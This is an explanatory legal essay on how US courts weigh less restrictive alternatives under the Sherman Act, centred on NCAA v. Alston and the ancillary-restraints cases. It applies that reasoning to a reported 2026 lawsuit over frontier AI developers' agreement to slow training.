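# Less Restrictive Alternatives in US Antitrust Law after NCAA v. Alston, and Their Application to an AI Training Pause

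## When courts ask whether an agreement restrains too much

In US antitrust law, a less restrictive alternative is another arrangement that would achieve the proven benefit of an agreement while limiting competition less. The idea matters when competitors agree to limit competition among themselves, for instance by capping workers' pay, and defend the agreement by citing a benefit. A plaintiff who shows that a much narrower agreement would have produced the same benefit may win even if everything the defendants say about the benefit is true. Most such suits end before anyone argues about alternatives, and in some the court doesn't allow the argument. Whether a court considers alternatives depends on how it classifies the agreement and on who has to prove what.

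### Section 1 and the need for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several States". Courts have long read it to outlaw only unreasonable restraints, a settled view that the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018). They read it this way because a literal reading would outlaw much ordinary business. For example, a bakery that promises to buy all its flour from one mill for a year has restrained its own trade.

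Section 1 also requires an agreement. A company that decides on its own to close a factory or drop a research program has made no agreement with a rival, so section 1 does not apply, however much its customers lose. (Section 2 covers monopolization, which one firm can commit alone.) Section 1 does apply if two rivals agree to do the same thing. The distinction makes economic sense because a firm that cuts back alone risks losing customers to a competitor, and an agreement with that competitor removes the risk.

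Lawyers call agreements between competitors "horizontal" and agreements between firms at different levels of distribution, such as a manufacturer and a shop, "vertical". Courts are much more suspicious of horizontal agreements.

### How closely a court looks

Some horizontal agreements are so reliably harmful that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. This is the per se rule. It covers restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", of which price fixing is the standard example. Once the plaintiff has proved a price-fixing agreement, the defendants cannot argue that the price was fair or the motive good. Nor can anyone argue about narrower versions. Hovenkamp (2021), in *A Miser's Rule of Reason*, imagines firms that fix the price of widgets at $10 and observes that no court would call a fixed price of $9 a less restrictive alternative.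 (Herbert Hovenkamp is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania and co-author of a treatise that the Supreme Court cites often.)

Because the per se rule doesn't let defendants justify a restraint, judges are supposed to be slow to extend it. In *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on what colleges could give their athletes, the Supreme Court said that courts should apply the rule to a type of restraint only after they have "considerable experience" with that type and can predict with confidence that they would find it unlawful in all or almost all instances.

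A full inquiry under the rule of reason is at the other extreme from a per se case. The court examines the agreement's harm, its benefits and any narrower way to obtain those benefits. Courts analyze most restraints this way. The inquiry used to have almost no structure. In 1918 Justice Louis Brandeis told courts to consider the history of the business, the state of the market before and after the restraint, and the restraint's actual or probable effect. According to Hovenkamp, the parties could submit everything relevant to the business and see what persuaded the court, which led to enormous records and very long trials.

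Courts sometimes use an abbreviated review known as a "quick look" to approve an agreement. The Court in *Alston* recalled a case about a joint venture of moving companies that held between 5.1 and 6 percent of its market. If the venture had cut its output, the firms with the other 94 percent would have taken over the business, so the judge needed to know little else before approving the arrangement. Courts can also use a quick look to condemn an agreement that obviously threatens prices and output. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to use quick looks, however. By Hovenkamp's count, it had discussed them in three cases before *Alston* and declined to use one in all three. He prefers a sliding scale, on which the evidence a court needs depends on how suspicious the restraint looks.

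### The three steps

The modern rule of reason divides the burden of proof between the parties. Courts now quote the version from *American Express*, where both sides had accepted it.

| Step | Who must prove it | What that party must prove | What follows if the proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plaintiff | The restraint substantially harms competition, to the detriment of consumers in the relevant market | The defendant wins |
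| 2 | Defendant | The restraint has a procompetitive benefit | The plaintiff wins, with no need to discuss alternatives |
| 3 | Plaintiff | Less restrictive means could reasonably achieve that benefit | The defendant usually wins, though a court may still weigh harm against benefit |

A procompetitive benefit is an improvement in products, output or competition that courts accept as justification for a restraint. Hovenkamp argues that it is practical to have the plaintiff show harm and the defendant show benefits, because a plaintiff ought to be able to explain how a restraint hurts competition, and the defendant, who wrote the restraint, should know best what it was for.

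Most plaintiffs lose at the first step, where they must show a substantial anticompetitive effect. *Alston* cites a count by professors who found that, of 897 rule-of-reason cases decided since 1977, courts disposed of 809 because the plaintiff had not shown one. The plaintiffs in *American Express* lost this way. The company's contracts forbade merchants to steer customers toward cards with lower fees, and the federal government and several states sued and won after a seven-week trial. They had evidence that the share of each purchase that American Express charged merchants had risen by an average of 0.09 percent between 2005 and 2010. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this evidence covered only one side of the market. A card network sells one product, the transaction, to a merchant and a cardholder at once, so the plaintiffs had to show that the whole transaction had become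 too expensive, that the number of transactions had fallen, or that competition between networks had suffered in some other way. The number of transactions had grown by 30 percent between 2008 and 2013, and the plaintiffs had not shown either of the other effects, so American Express never had to justify its rule.

Hovenkamp thinks the case was wrongly decided, and his arithmetic is hard to dismiss. If a large purchase costs the merchant $15 in fees with American Express and $10 with Visa, the merchant could offer the customer $3 off to switch cards. The merchant would keep $2, and the customer would accept only if $3 was worth more to her than the American Express rewards. American Express's rule blocked these bargains, which would have benefited both merchants and cardholders. Hovenkamp thinks the first step should work more like the test for a search warrant, where the plaintiff presents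 enough evidence for reasonable suspicion and the defendant must then explain the restraint.

Plaintiffs have an easier time challenging an agreement between competitors than a vertical restraint. They can rely on direct evidence, such as lower output, higher prices or worse quality, or on indirect evidence, meaning proof of market power plus some evidence that the restraint harms competition. The government lost *American Express* over market definition, but that case concerned a vertical restraint. In a footnote, the Court explained that it had not needed to define the market precisely in earlier cases where competitors had agreed not to compete in some respect.

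Failing at the second step can be expensive for defendants. The NCAA, the body that runs US college sports, once capped the salaries of some basketball coaches. In 1998 a federal appeals court found no procompetitive benefit to weigh against the harm, so, as Hovenkamp recounts, it had no reason to consider less restrictive alternatives. The coaches later settled for $54.5 million.

The law is less clear when the plaintiff fails at the third step. The agreement then has a real harm and a real benefit, and nobody has found a narrower way to get the benefit. The three steps as the Supreme Court stated them do not include any further weighing of the harm against the benefit. Hovenkamp treats such balancing as a last resort for this situation. He doubts that judges can do it except in the easiest cases, because they would have to put a value on both the harm and the benefit. He sees the search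 for an alternative partly as a way to spare courts that task.

### An example: the shared laboratory

Suppose two rival battery makers build a laboratory together to develop a new kind of cell, and each sends 30 engineers. The firms also agree not to hire each other's employees, in any department, for five years. Together they employ 3,000 battery engineers, one of whom sues.

Without the laboratory, the promise would be a naked restraint, meaning one between competitors that supports no legitimate collaboration, and a court would probably condemn it under the per se rule. With the laboratory, a court may apply the rule of reason instead, provided that the promise is reasonably necessary to the joint work and so counts as an ancillary restraint. A court would not take that necessity for granted. In a passage quoted in *Alston*, an appeals court remarked that McDonald's franchises may coordinate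 on a new hamburger, but that this does not entitle them to agree on the wages of counter workers. The rest of this example assumes that the battery makers' promise qualifies as ancillary.

As evidence of harm, the engineer first shows that the two firms employ 80 percent of the region's battery engineers, that job offers between them stopped when the agreement began, and that annual raises fell from 4 percent to 1 percent. This should be enough. She doesn't need to show that battery prices rose, because Hovenkamp reads *Alston* as confirming that a cartel that holds down wages is unlawful regardless of product prices. If the firms had employed only 5 percent of the region's engineers, her case would probably have ended here, because she could have worked for another employer.

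The firms must now prove a benefit. They show that an earlier joint project collapsed when one partner hired away the other's team, and that neither would have sent its best people to the laboratory without some protection. If the judge believes them, they can set a gain in innovation against the lower pay. If they can say only that competition was making engineers too expensive, they lose at once, because that is a complaint about competition itself. Even the innovation defense raises a legal question, because the benefit arises in the market for batteries and the harm in the market for engineers. The parties in *Alston* accepted weighing a benefit in one market against a harm in another, and the Court expressly took no view on whether that is allowed.

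Finally, the engineer must describe a narrower promise that would also protect the laboratory. She proposes a ban that covers only the 60 people who work there and ends when the project does. The other 2,940 engineers have never been inside the laboratory, and she can point to a similar clause in a venture that one of the firms ran successfully with another partner. On those facts she should win, and the court should strike down the broad ban even though the firms were right about the danger of poaching. But if she suggests only that everyone sign a confidentiality agreement, and the firms show that such agreements failed to hold the earlier team together, she has not met her burden and the ban probably stands. The firms never have to prove that theirs was the narrowest ban possible. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court considered how much narrower an alternative like the engineer's must be.

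### Why breadth matters for AI developers

The same questions now face frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of their leaders discussed slowing down together in 2026, and in September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to do so. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing its own work for safety, which is the distinction that section 1 makes. An agreement to train fewer or smaller models looks like an agreement to limit output, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court that saw it that way would condemn it per se. If the court applied the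 rule of reason instead, the agreement's breadth could decide the case, because a plaintiff could concede that some restraint was justified and still argue that this one was far wider than necessary.

One of the two main forms of proposed joint slowdown is a blanket halt, an agreement to stop all training above a set size for a set time, regardless of test results. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, the best-known call for something similar, asked all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no lab paused.

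An evaluation-triggered limit begins when a model fails a specified test and ends when specified safeguards are confirmed. The test would normally be a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon. Felstead describes one such scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. Work resumes after the developers investigate and mitigate the capability and meet defined safety thresholds.

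Under such a scheme, developers compete as before until a model fails, so a plaintiff challenging a blanket halt could point to it as the obvious less restrictive alternative. The scheme may still be unlawful. Because one firm's failed test would stop another firm's work, Felstead thinks a formal commitment of this kind also risks per se condemnation. Even under the rule of reason, he adds, a court might refuse to count safety as a procompetitive benefit. The developers would then lose at the second step, however narrow their agreement.

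## What NCAA v. Alston decided about narrower alternatives

The engineer in the battery example won because most of the hiring ban did nothing to protect the laboratory. The college athletes in the Supreme Court's *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021) won for much the same reason, but only against the limits on education-related benefits. The limits on pay unrelated to education, which they had also challenged, stayed in place.

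### The rules and the trial

About 1,100 colleges and universities belong to the NCAA. Roughly 350 of them compete in Division I, the top level, which consists of 32 leagues called conferences. At the time of the case, broadcast rights to the Division I men's basketball tournament were worth $1.1 billion a year, and the best-paid football coaches earned nearly $11 million. But the colleges had agreed to limit what they could give the players, and the NCAA punished members that exceeded the limits.

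A college could offer an athlete a scholarship up to the full cost of attendance, which covers tuition, fees, room, board, books and other student expenses. Above that level, the rules were inconsistent. A college could give a $10,000 graduate school award to no more than two athletes a year. But NCAA funds for helping athletes in need and rewarding academic achievement had no limit per athlete, and some athletes received tens of thousands of dollars from them. Athletes could also receive several thousand dollars a year for taking part in sports and doing well, sometimes as gift cards that worked like cash.

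Current and former players in top-level football and in men's and women's basketball sued the NCAA and 11 conferences over the whole set of limits on athletes' compensation. After a ten-day trial without a jury, a federal judge in California issued an injunction in March 2019. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed her decision in full in 2020, and the Supreme Court unanimously affirmed the Ninth Circuit's ruling in June 2021.

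The athletes had little trouble proving harm. The judge found that the NCAA and its members had monopsony power, the power of a dominant buyer to hold down the price of what it buys. Elite players had nowhere comparable to sell their labor, and colleges would have offered them more without the limits. The NCAA did not meaningfully dispute any of this.

The NCAA had much more trouble proving that its limits on pay had a benefit. The judge rejected its arguments that the limits increased the output of college sports and kept teams evenly matched. The defense that reached the Supreme Court was amateurism. The NCAA argued that fans value college sports as something different from professional sports, so limits on pay preserve a choice for viewers. The judge found no coherent definition of amateurism in the NCAA's rules or arguments, and a former commissioner of one of the richest conferences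 testified that he had never been clear what the word meant.

There was also little evidence that fans cared about the particular limits. The NCAA's economist had studied no standard measure of demand, such as ticket sales or ratings. He had interviewed people connected with the NCAA and its colleges, whom the defense lawyers had chosen. In a survey of 1,086 consumers, 31.7 percent picked "amateurs and/or not paid" as a reason for watching, but respondents were not asked whether they would watch less if players received more. The athletes' economist found that revenue had gone up after 2015, when colleges began to offer larger scholarships. The University of Nebraska had started to offer its athletes up to $7,500 for graduate school, study abroad or an internship, and there was no sign that it had lost fans as a result.

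The judge accepted testimony that audiences would shrink if college games came to look like professional ones. She therefore found that banning unlimited payments unrelated to education, like those professional players receive, might help preserve demand. This was the only benefit the NCAA established, and it did not justify limits on tutoring or graduate scholarships, because nobody would confuse those with a professional's salary. She thought tutoring and scholarships would, if anything, remind fans that the players were students.

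### What the injunction changed

At the third step, the judge required the athletes to show that "substantially less restrictive alternative rules" would achieve the same benefit. She refused their request to lift all the limits because professional-level cash payments might blur the line between college and professional sports that fans cared about. The same court, the Northern District of California, noted in *Grant House vs NCAA Order Granting Final Approval to Settlement* (2025) that the athletes in *Alston* had lost their challenge to the rules against pay for athletic services. The alternative she accepted kept the limits that supported the proven benefit and removed most of the others.

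| What an athlete might receive | What NCAA members could still agree on |
|---|---|
| Athletic scholarship | A cap at the full cost of attendance |
| Cash or benefits unrelated to education | A cap or a ban |
| Non-cash education-related benefits from a college or conference, such as tutoring or a graduate scholarship | No cap, but rules on what counts as education-related and how colleges provide it |
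| Cash awards for academic achievement or graduation | A cap no lower than the cap on athletic awards |

The NCAA could not cap academic awards below its cap on athletic awards, which was then $5,980 a year. The judge allowed some cap because unlimited cash for good grades could turn into a salary. She based the minimum on the athletic cap because the NCAA already let colleges pay up to that much for athletic performance, and the evidence showed that fans hadn't lost interest. If the NCAA thought the minimum was too high, it could reduce it by lowering the athletic cap.

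The injunction applied only to the NCAA and to agreements covering more than one conference. As the Supreme Court pointed out, a single conference could bring back every forbidden limit the next day, or adopt stricter ones. Hovenkamp finds this peculiar, since a conference is itself an agreement among competing colleges. Market power probably explains the exemption. Arthur (2021), in *NCAA v. Alston*, notes that individual conferences lack such power. The athletes' economist had calculated that if each conference set its own limits, the market for football recruits would be only moderately concentrated and the market for basketball recruits unconcentrated. A recruit who disliked one conference's limits could then sign with a college in another.

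### Substantially less restrictive, but not the least restrictive

The NCAA told the Supreme Court that the judge had in effect made it prove that every rule was the least restrictive way to keep fans watching. It argued that she had measured the harm of the pay rules as a package but looked for their benefits one rule at a time. A rule that contributed a little to a useful package might fail that test even if the package was justified.

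Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, agreed with the NCAA that antitrust law does not require a business to use "anything like the least restrictive means" of achieving a legitimate aim. A skilled lawyer can imagine a less restrictive version of almost any joint arrangement, so a court that accepted every such idea could interfere with useful agreements while adding little competition. Fear of lawsuits would also discourage other firms from making such agreements.

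But Gorsuch did not think the judge had applied a least-restrictive test. She had required the NCAA to show only that its rules collectively produced a procompetitive benefit, and it had not persuaded her of most of the benefits it claimed. The athletes had then shown that the NCAA could achieve the one it did prove with much looser limits on education-related benefits. Gorsuch wrote that a restraint can fail to the extent that "substantially less restrictive means exist to achieve any proven procompetitive benefits".

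The two statements are consistent because the *Alston* test differs from a least-restrictive test in who has to prove what and in how large a difference counts. A least-restrictive test would require the defendant to rule out every narrower arrangement, even one that was only slightly narrower. Under *Alston*, the plaintiff has to prove that an alternative would achieve the benefit, and the alternative must be significantly less restrictive. If the athletes had asked only that colleges be free to give three graduate awards a year instead of two, they might have been right that three would do no harm. But the judge had said that courts may not use antitrust law to make "marginal adjustments to broadly reasonable market restraints", and a third award would have been a marginal adjustment. Removing the limits on a whole category of benefits was a larger change.

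The word "proven" also mattered, because the judge compared the alternative with the benefit that the evidence supported, which was smaller than the NCAA's claimed aim of preserving amateurism. If the NCAA had shown that fans would stop watching once players received free graduate degrees, the athletes would have lost on that point, because their alternative would not have preserved demand. The NCAA tried to avoid this comparison by arguing that the judge had redefined its product. The Supreme Court answered that a party cannot escape review by relabeling a restraint as a feature of the product. Otherwise no alternative could succeed, because college sports with better-paid players would by definition be a different product.

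Gorsuch acknowledged that the weakness of the NCAA's evidence at the second step had affected the third. Quoting the treatise that Hovenkamp co-wrote, he observed that the two questions can collapse into one. If a restraint does nothing for the legitimate aim, the parties can serve that aim equally well by abandoning the restraint, which is certainly less restrictive. Something close to this happened in *Alston*. The athletes identified limits that did nothing for demand, and the judge removed them. The athletes did not have to design a new system for college sports and predict how it would work.

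A plaintiff who wants to replace one working arrangement with another has more to prove. Hovenkamp gives the example of a joint venture that collects patents to the point where it unreasonably excludes competitors. The venture shows that one of the patents helps it innovate. The plaintiff might answer that a non-exclusive license would let the venture use the technology without preventing others from using it. A court would then have to decide whether the license would give the venture everything it needed.

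The trial judge had also described the NCAA's rules as "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary", a phrase from *O'Bannon*, an earlier case about athletes' pay. Gorsuch relied on it to reassure the NCAA. He wrote that the judge had found a violation only after reaching this conclusion, and that such a demanding standard was hardly likely to lead to judges managing legitimate business decisions.

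It is less clear whether every plaintiff must prove as much. When Gorsuch stated the key question at the third step, he asked only whether substantially less restrictive rules existed. A rule can be much stricter than necessary and still have a sensible explanation, such as that a simple ban is easier to enforce than a complicated limit. A plaintiff might defeat such a rule if showing a substantially less restrictive alternative is enough, but lose if the rule must also be inexplicable. The Court did not have to choose between these tests because the NCAA had so little explanation for its rules. When a lawyer asked the NCAA's witness whether raising the number of graduate awards from two per college to five would be inconsistent with amateurism, the witness could say only that the members had thought two was a reasonable cap.

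### The warnings against micromanagement

The NCAA also complained that the injunction would let a court micromanage its business. The Supreme Court took the general danger seriously. It warned that the costs of supervising a detailed order can exceed the efficiency gains, and that the order may suppress innovation or even help competitors collude. Gorsuch wrote that judges make poor "central planners". They are not experts in the industries that come before them and should resist the temptation to set prices and quantities. They must also be ready to change an order when the market changes.

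Gorsuch thought that this injunction avoided the danger. The NCAA feared that colleges would disguise salaries as internships at a sneaker company or a car dealership. But the injunction covered only benefits from colleges and conferences, so the NCAA could still ban payments from anyone else, and it could police phony internships at the colleges too. The NCAA also feared that colleges would buy athletes luxury cars to get to class, but Gorsuch replied that it could still enforce a "no Lamborghini" rule. If it wanted a firmer line, it could define education-related benefits itself and ask the judge to add the definition to the injunction. It had asked her for clarification only once, about the exact cap on academic awards, and had quickly received an answer.

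The judge could leave this much to the NCAA because her alternative mostly prohibited certain limits, so the court did not have to run college sports. An alternative that worked only with day-to-day court supervision would be much harder to defend after *Alston*.

The minimum for academic awards is the hardest part of the injunction to reconcile with these warnings. The NCAA called awards of that size "the very definition of a professional salary", but this objection was weak because it already allowed athletic awards of the same size. Hovenkamp objects more persuasively that the minimum put the judge uncomfortably close to regulating prices, like a court that told the widget makers in his example to fix their price at $9 instead of $10. His objection is somewhat weaker because the judge used the NCAA's own figure and tied it to evidence about fans. But she still decided how low a price-fixing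 agreement could go, and a court could not safely do the same in a case where the defendants had no figure of their own.

### What nobody contested

Most of the usual antitrust issues were undisputed when *Alston* reached the Supreme Court. The NCAA did not contest the market definition or its power in that market. It accepted that its limits reduced athletes' pay, and nobody questioned that lower pay also reduced the number of athletes who took part. The NCAA also did not argue that the athletes had to show harm to fans as well as to themselves. Gorsuch described the case as "admitted horizontal price fixing in a market where the defendants exercise monopoly control", and said that the Court took these matters as given and expressed no views on them.

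These concessions limit how much the result helps other plaintiffs. The athletes reached the third step against a defendant that had conceded the first, where most plaintiffs lose. AI developers who had agreed to a pause would have good reason to contest the market definition, their market power and the harm to competition.

The athletes did not object to weighing a benefit for fans against harm to players, so the Court left open the question from the battery example, whether a benefit in one market can justify harm in another. Hovenkamp thinks that it generally cannot, and certainly not for naked restraints. A 2021 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *NCAA v. Alston*, reaches the same conclusion from two older Supreme Court cases. In *Philadelphia National Bank*, a merger case, the Court feared that if such benefits counted, every firm in an industry could keep merging until it was as big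 as the leader. In *Topco*, a Sherman Act case, it refused to let private parties give up competition in one part of the economy to promote it in another that they thought more important. If courts followed this reasoning in college sports, the NCAA would lose the only benefit it had proved. Its remaining limits would then fail at the second step, before courts considered alternatives.

The Supreme Court did not rule on those remaining limits because the athletes had not appealed the part of the decision they lost. Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the opinion but wrote in a separate concurrence, which no other justice joined, that he doubted the limits were lawful. He thought it circular to defend unpaid labor by saying that it defines the product, and said restaurants could not agree to cut cooks' wages on the theory that customers prefer food from low-paid cooks. Days after the decision,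 the NCAA began to let athletes earn money from endorsements, which the ruling had not required, as the *Harvard Law Review* comment notes.

### Whether the test became harder or easier

Lawyers disagreed in 2021 about whether the opinion had made cases harder to win for plaintiffs or for defendants. Arthur, a law professor at Emory University who had joined a brief on the NCAA's side, liked what the Court said about second-guessing business judgments but objected to what it then allowed. In his view, the trial judge had accepted the NCAA's basic point, that substantial limits on pay are needed to distinguish college sports from professional ones, but had then gone through the limits and written a "detailed laundry list" of the benefits that colleges could offer. He considered this exactly the second-guessing that the Court claimed to condemn. He hoped that lower courts would follow what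 the Court had said rather than what it had done, and would accept only alternatives that were substantially less restrictive and equally effective. He concluded that the law was unclear for the time being.

Carrier and Sagers, in *The Alston Case*, argue almost the reverse. They wrote the brief on the athletes' side that supplied the earlier count of 897 cases, and they say the lower courts used the most demanding version of the test that any court had applied in four decades. An alternative counted only if the existing rule was patently and inexplicably too strict and the alternative did not significantly increase costs. They think this comes close to the "reasonable necessity" standard that the NCAA preferred. They also reject the complaint about judging benefits rule by rule. They found no case among the 897 in which a court had bundled a defendant's justifications as the NCAA wanted.

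Both sides had argued the case, so neither is neutral, but they mostly address different questions. Carrier and Sagers have the better account of the standard. In *American Express*, the Court had asked only whether "less anticompetitive means" could reasonably achieve the benefit. In *Alston*, it repeated that test and then asked for alternatives that were *substantially* less restrictive, without acknowledging the change. The trial judge had taken that wording from earlier decisions in the Ninth Circuit, but defendants elsewhere can now cite the Supreme Court for it.

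Arthur is right that the judge took a package of rules apart and kept only the pieces that worked. I don't think this amounts to the fine measurement of efficiency he fears, except perhaps in the minimum for academic awards.

For most of the rules, the district judge only had to ask whether the NCAA had any evidence that a limit mattered to fans, and usually it had none. According to Carrier and Sagers, the Ninth Circuit also observed that the NCAA had set its limits on education-related benefits without consulting any study of demand.

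## Showing that a restraint is reasonably necessary to a collaboration

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to the NCAA instead of the per se rule, because colleges that play one another must agree on the size of the field and the number of players. Most other competitors who limit output, prices or hiring must show that they qualify for the rule of reason. They usually do this by showing that their restraint is ancillary, that is, reasonably necessary to a legitimate collaboration. If they fail, the per se rule applies.

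The idea goes back to 1898, when Judge William Howard Taft wrote that courts could uphold a restraint if a party to a lawful contract needed it to enjoy what the contract promised. Werden (2007) writes in *The Ancillary Restraints Doctrine After Dagher* that Taft's innovation went largely unnoticed until Robert Bork took it up in 1959.

This test overlaps with the third step of the rule of reason, because both concern whether a restraint is broader than necessary. But they apply at different points in a case, and a different party usually bears the burden of proof on each.

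| | Ancillary-restraint test | Third step |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether the restraint escapes the per se rule | To decide whether a restraint with a proven benefit is unlawful anyway |
| Timing | Before the rule of reason begins | After the plaintiff has proved harm and the defendant a benefit |
| Burden | Usually on the defendant | On the plaintiff |
| Strictness | Reasonable necessity, which some courts read as little more than a plausible contribution | An alternative that is substantially less restrictive and still achieves the benefit |

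The engineer in the battery example would much rather win at the earlier stage, because if the hiring ban is not ancillary, she doesn't have to prove market power, lower pay or a workable narrower ban. How easily the firms can defeat her at that stage depends partly on where she sues, because the federal appeals courts, or circuits, disagree about how closely a restraint must fit the collaboration.

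### Shared stores and moving vans

In the Seventh Circuit's *Polk Bros., Inc. v. Forest City Enterprises, Inc.* (1985), two retailers had collaborated on a shared building. Polk sold appliances and furniture, and Forest City sold lumber, tools and building materials. In 1972 they began planning a store in Burbank, Illinois, with separate entrances and one parking lot, and each promised not to sell many of the other's main products there. When Forest City bought its half in 1978, the companies extended the promises for 50 years. New managers at Forest City later wanted to sell appliances, and the trial court held that the promises were a per se unlawful division of the market.

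Judge Frank Easterbrook, writing for the appeals court, disagreed. If two people meet and decide not to compete, he wrote, the restraint is naked. If an employer gives a new salesman its customer lists and he promises not to compete with it, the promise is ancillary, because the employer can now trust him with more of the business. Easterbrook thought a court should ask whether the agreement promoted productivity when the parties made it, rather than judge it at the end of the job, when only the restraint is left. If the agreement "arguably did", the court must apply the rule of reason. This test requires only a loose fit between the restraint and the collaboration. Easterbrook also told courts to be very sure that a category of conduct is anticompetitive before condemning it per se, so any doubt helps the defendant.

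A year later, Bork, by then a judge, wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in the moving-company case that *Alston* cited for its tiny market share. Atlas, the sixth-largest US van line, worked through 490 independent agents. Deregulation made it easier for these agents to carry goods between states on their own account. Some did so using Atlas equipment and training without paying Atlas, which could still be liable for shipments that seemed to be its own. Atlas announced that it would drop any agent who continued to carry interstate goods on its own account. An agent could still run an independent business through a separate company with a new name, as long as that company did not use Atlas's facilities or services.

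Several agents sued, calling the policy a boycott. Bork (1986) held in *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines, Inc.* that the policy was ancillary because it stopped the agents from free riding on services that Atlas paid for. If the free riding had continued, Atlas would have had less reason to spend money on the network. The restraint fit its purpose more closely than the one in *Polk Bros.* did, because Atlas had evidence of the free riding and its policy left the agents a way to compete. The trial judge had thought it significant that Atlas chose this option over an outright ban.

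### How little necessity can mean

*Major League Baseball Properties v. Salvino* (2008) concerned a company through which baseball teams jointly licensed their logos. A toy maker argued that the teams were fixing prices by licensing only through that company and sharing the profits. In a Second Circuit concurrence, future Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked whether these terms were reasonably necessary to the benefits of licensing together. She thought they were, because they kept individual teams from free riding on the joint effort. The Justice Department's *Brief of Amicus United States of America in Support of Neither Party* (2020) quotes her statement that a restraint passing this test gets rule-of-reason review in the context of the venture "as a whole". A restraint that supports none of the venture's benefits doesn't get that protection. Her concurrence gives more guidance on how closely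 a restraint must fit those benefits than on who bears the burden of proof.

The Sixth Circuit required a much weaker showing in 2019. Four hospitals in Dayton, Ohio, ran some of their functions through a joint company and together provided more than 55 percent of the area's inpatient surgery. Sixty physicians opened a rival hospital in 2006. Executives of the joint company had told one of its shareholders that they would do whatever they needed to stop the rival from opening. The rival later accused the group of pressing insurers and doctors not to deal with it, and brought only a per se claim.

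In *Med. Ctr. At Elizabeth Place, LLC v. Atrium Health Sys*, Judge Batchelder (2019) treated conduct as per se illegal only if it is so obviously anticompetitive that it has "no plausibly procompetitive features". According to Jones Day (2019), a law firm, the court treated a restraint as reasonably ancillary if there was "a plausible way" in which it contributed to the joint venture's efficiencies. A ban on referring patients to the plaintiff, a rival of the hospitals in the venture, passed because it might have lowered the hospitals' costs, as the case summary in Justia's *Medical Center at Elizabeth Place, LLC v. Atrium Health System* (2019) explains. Batchelder called the standard a high hurdle for plaintiffs, and in practice it moves much of the burden onto them. She said the court had not decided whether the hospitals' conduct was good for competition overall. But the plaintiff had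 no rule-of-reason claim, so it lost, by two votes to one, when the court found that the conduct was not per se illegal.

The Ninth Circuit's test sounds stricter. In *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare*, Judge Smith (2021) wrote that a restraint must be subordinate to a separate, legitimate transaction and reasonably necessary to that transaction's procompetitive purpose. AMN, a large agency that supplied hospitals with travel nurses, had more requests than it could fill. It passed some of them to smaller rivals, including Aya, on condition that they did not solicit its employees. Aya became AMN's largest subcontractor, began recruiting AMN's staff in 2015, lost the contract and sued. Judge Smith found AMN's restraint reasonably necessary because AMN would probably have been less willing to share assignments with a rival that could recruit its staff, and hospitals would then have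 had fewer nurses.

Aya's best argument was that the promise had no end date. Aya cited *Blackburn v. Sweeney* (1995), in which the Seventh Circuit condemned a permanent agreement between former law partners not to advertise in each other's territory. Smith answered that those lawyers made their agreement as they were breaking up, when they had no joint work left to promote. AMN and Aya made theirs at the start of their collaboration, like the two stores in Burbank.

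The Justice Department had asked the court to adopt a stricter test. Under that test, a restraint is not reasonably necessary if "means significantly less restrictive of competition" could achieve the collaboration's benefits, and the defendant has to show that the restraint passes. The Department complained that the trial judge had relied on general testimony that such clauses can protect staffing firms, without examining this clause's scope or considering anything narrower. Its test would move much of the rule of reason's third step to an earlier stage and shift the burden from the plaintiff to the defendant. Smith rejected it, holding that courts should consider less restrictive alternatives within the rule of reason. Aya lost at the first step of that analysis because it could not show harm to competition.

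Smith is right that the two stages should stay separate, since a defendant who had to rule out every narrower arrangement to reach the rule of reason would face something close to the least-restrictive test that *Alston* rejected. But he gave the word "necessary" little effect. AMN probably needed some protection from poaching, but it is much less obvious that the protection had to outlast the collaboration. The trial court had not seriously examined that question.

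### North Dakota and North Carolina

Two years after *Aya*, the Seventh Circuit gave far more weight to a restraint's duration and geographic reach. McDonald's franchise agreements had barred each restaurant from hiring anyone who worked for another franchise, or for McDonald's itself, until six months after that person left. Two workers who could not take better-paid jobs at other franchises sued. The trial judge dismissed their per se claim because the clause appeared in franchise agreements, and new restaurants increase the output of food. That was their only remaining claim, because they had declined to allege that McDonald's had market power. One plaintiff would have struggled to prove market power, since 517 quick-service restaurants were within ten miles of her home.

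Easterbrook (2023), in *Leinani Deslandes v. McDonald's USA LLC*, revived the claim. He wrote that a restraint isn't ancillary just because it sits in the same contract as something useful, and that the trial judge had not asked how the hiring ban helped produce burgers. He could see one legitimate purpose for such a ban, which is that it would let a franchise recover the cost of training a worker. Without it, a rival franchise with the same kitchen could offer her slightly more and get the training for free. But if workers pay for their own training by accepting low wages at first, the same ban keeps them from ever collecting the higher wages their skills should bring, and it raises profits without raising output.

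Easterbrook used the clause's breadth to test which explanation was true. Restaurant workers look for jobs near home, yet the clause stopped a restaurant in North Dakota from hiring someone in North Carolina. It also lasted as long as the job plus six months, though a franchise might recover the cost of training much sooner. These facts suggest that nobody designed the clause around the purpose McDonald's would need to prove, but they don't rule out a legitimate purpose.

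He sent the case back for evidence and economic analysis without holding the clause unlawful. Because ancillarity is a defense, the workers did not have to disprove it in their complaint. Judge Kenneth Ripple, concurring, wrote that McDonald's had to prove that the clause was subordinate to a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary to it. He added that the clause's scope and duration might settle the matter early, because if nothing could justify them, the trial court would have less need to work through the harder economics.

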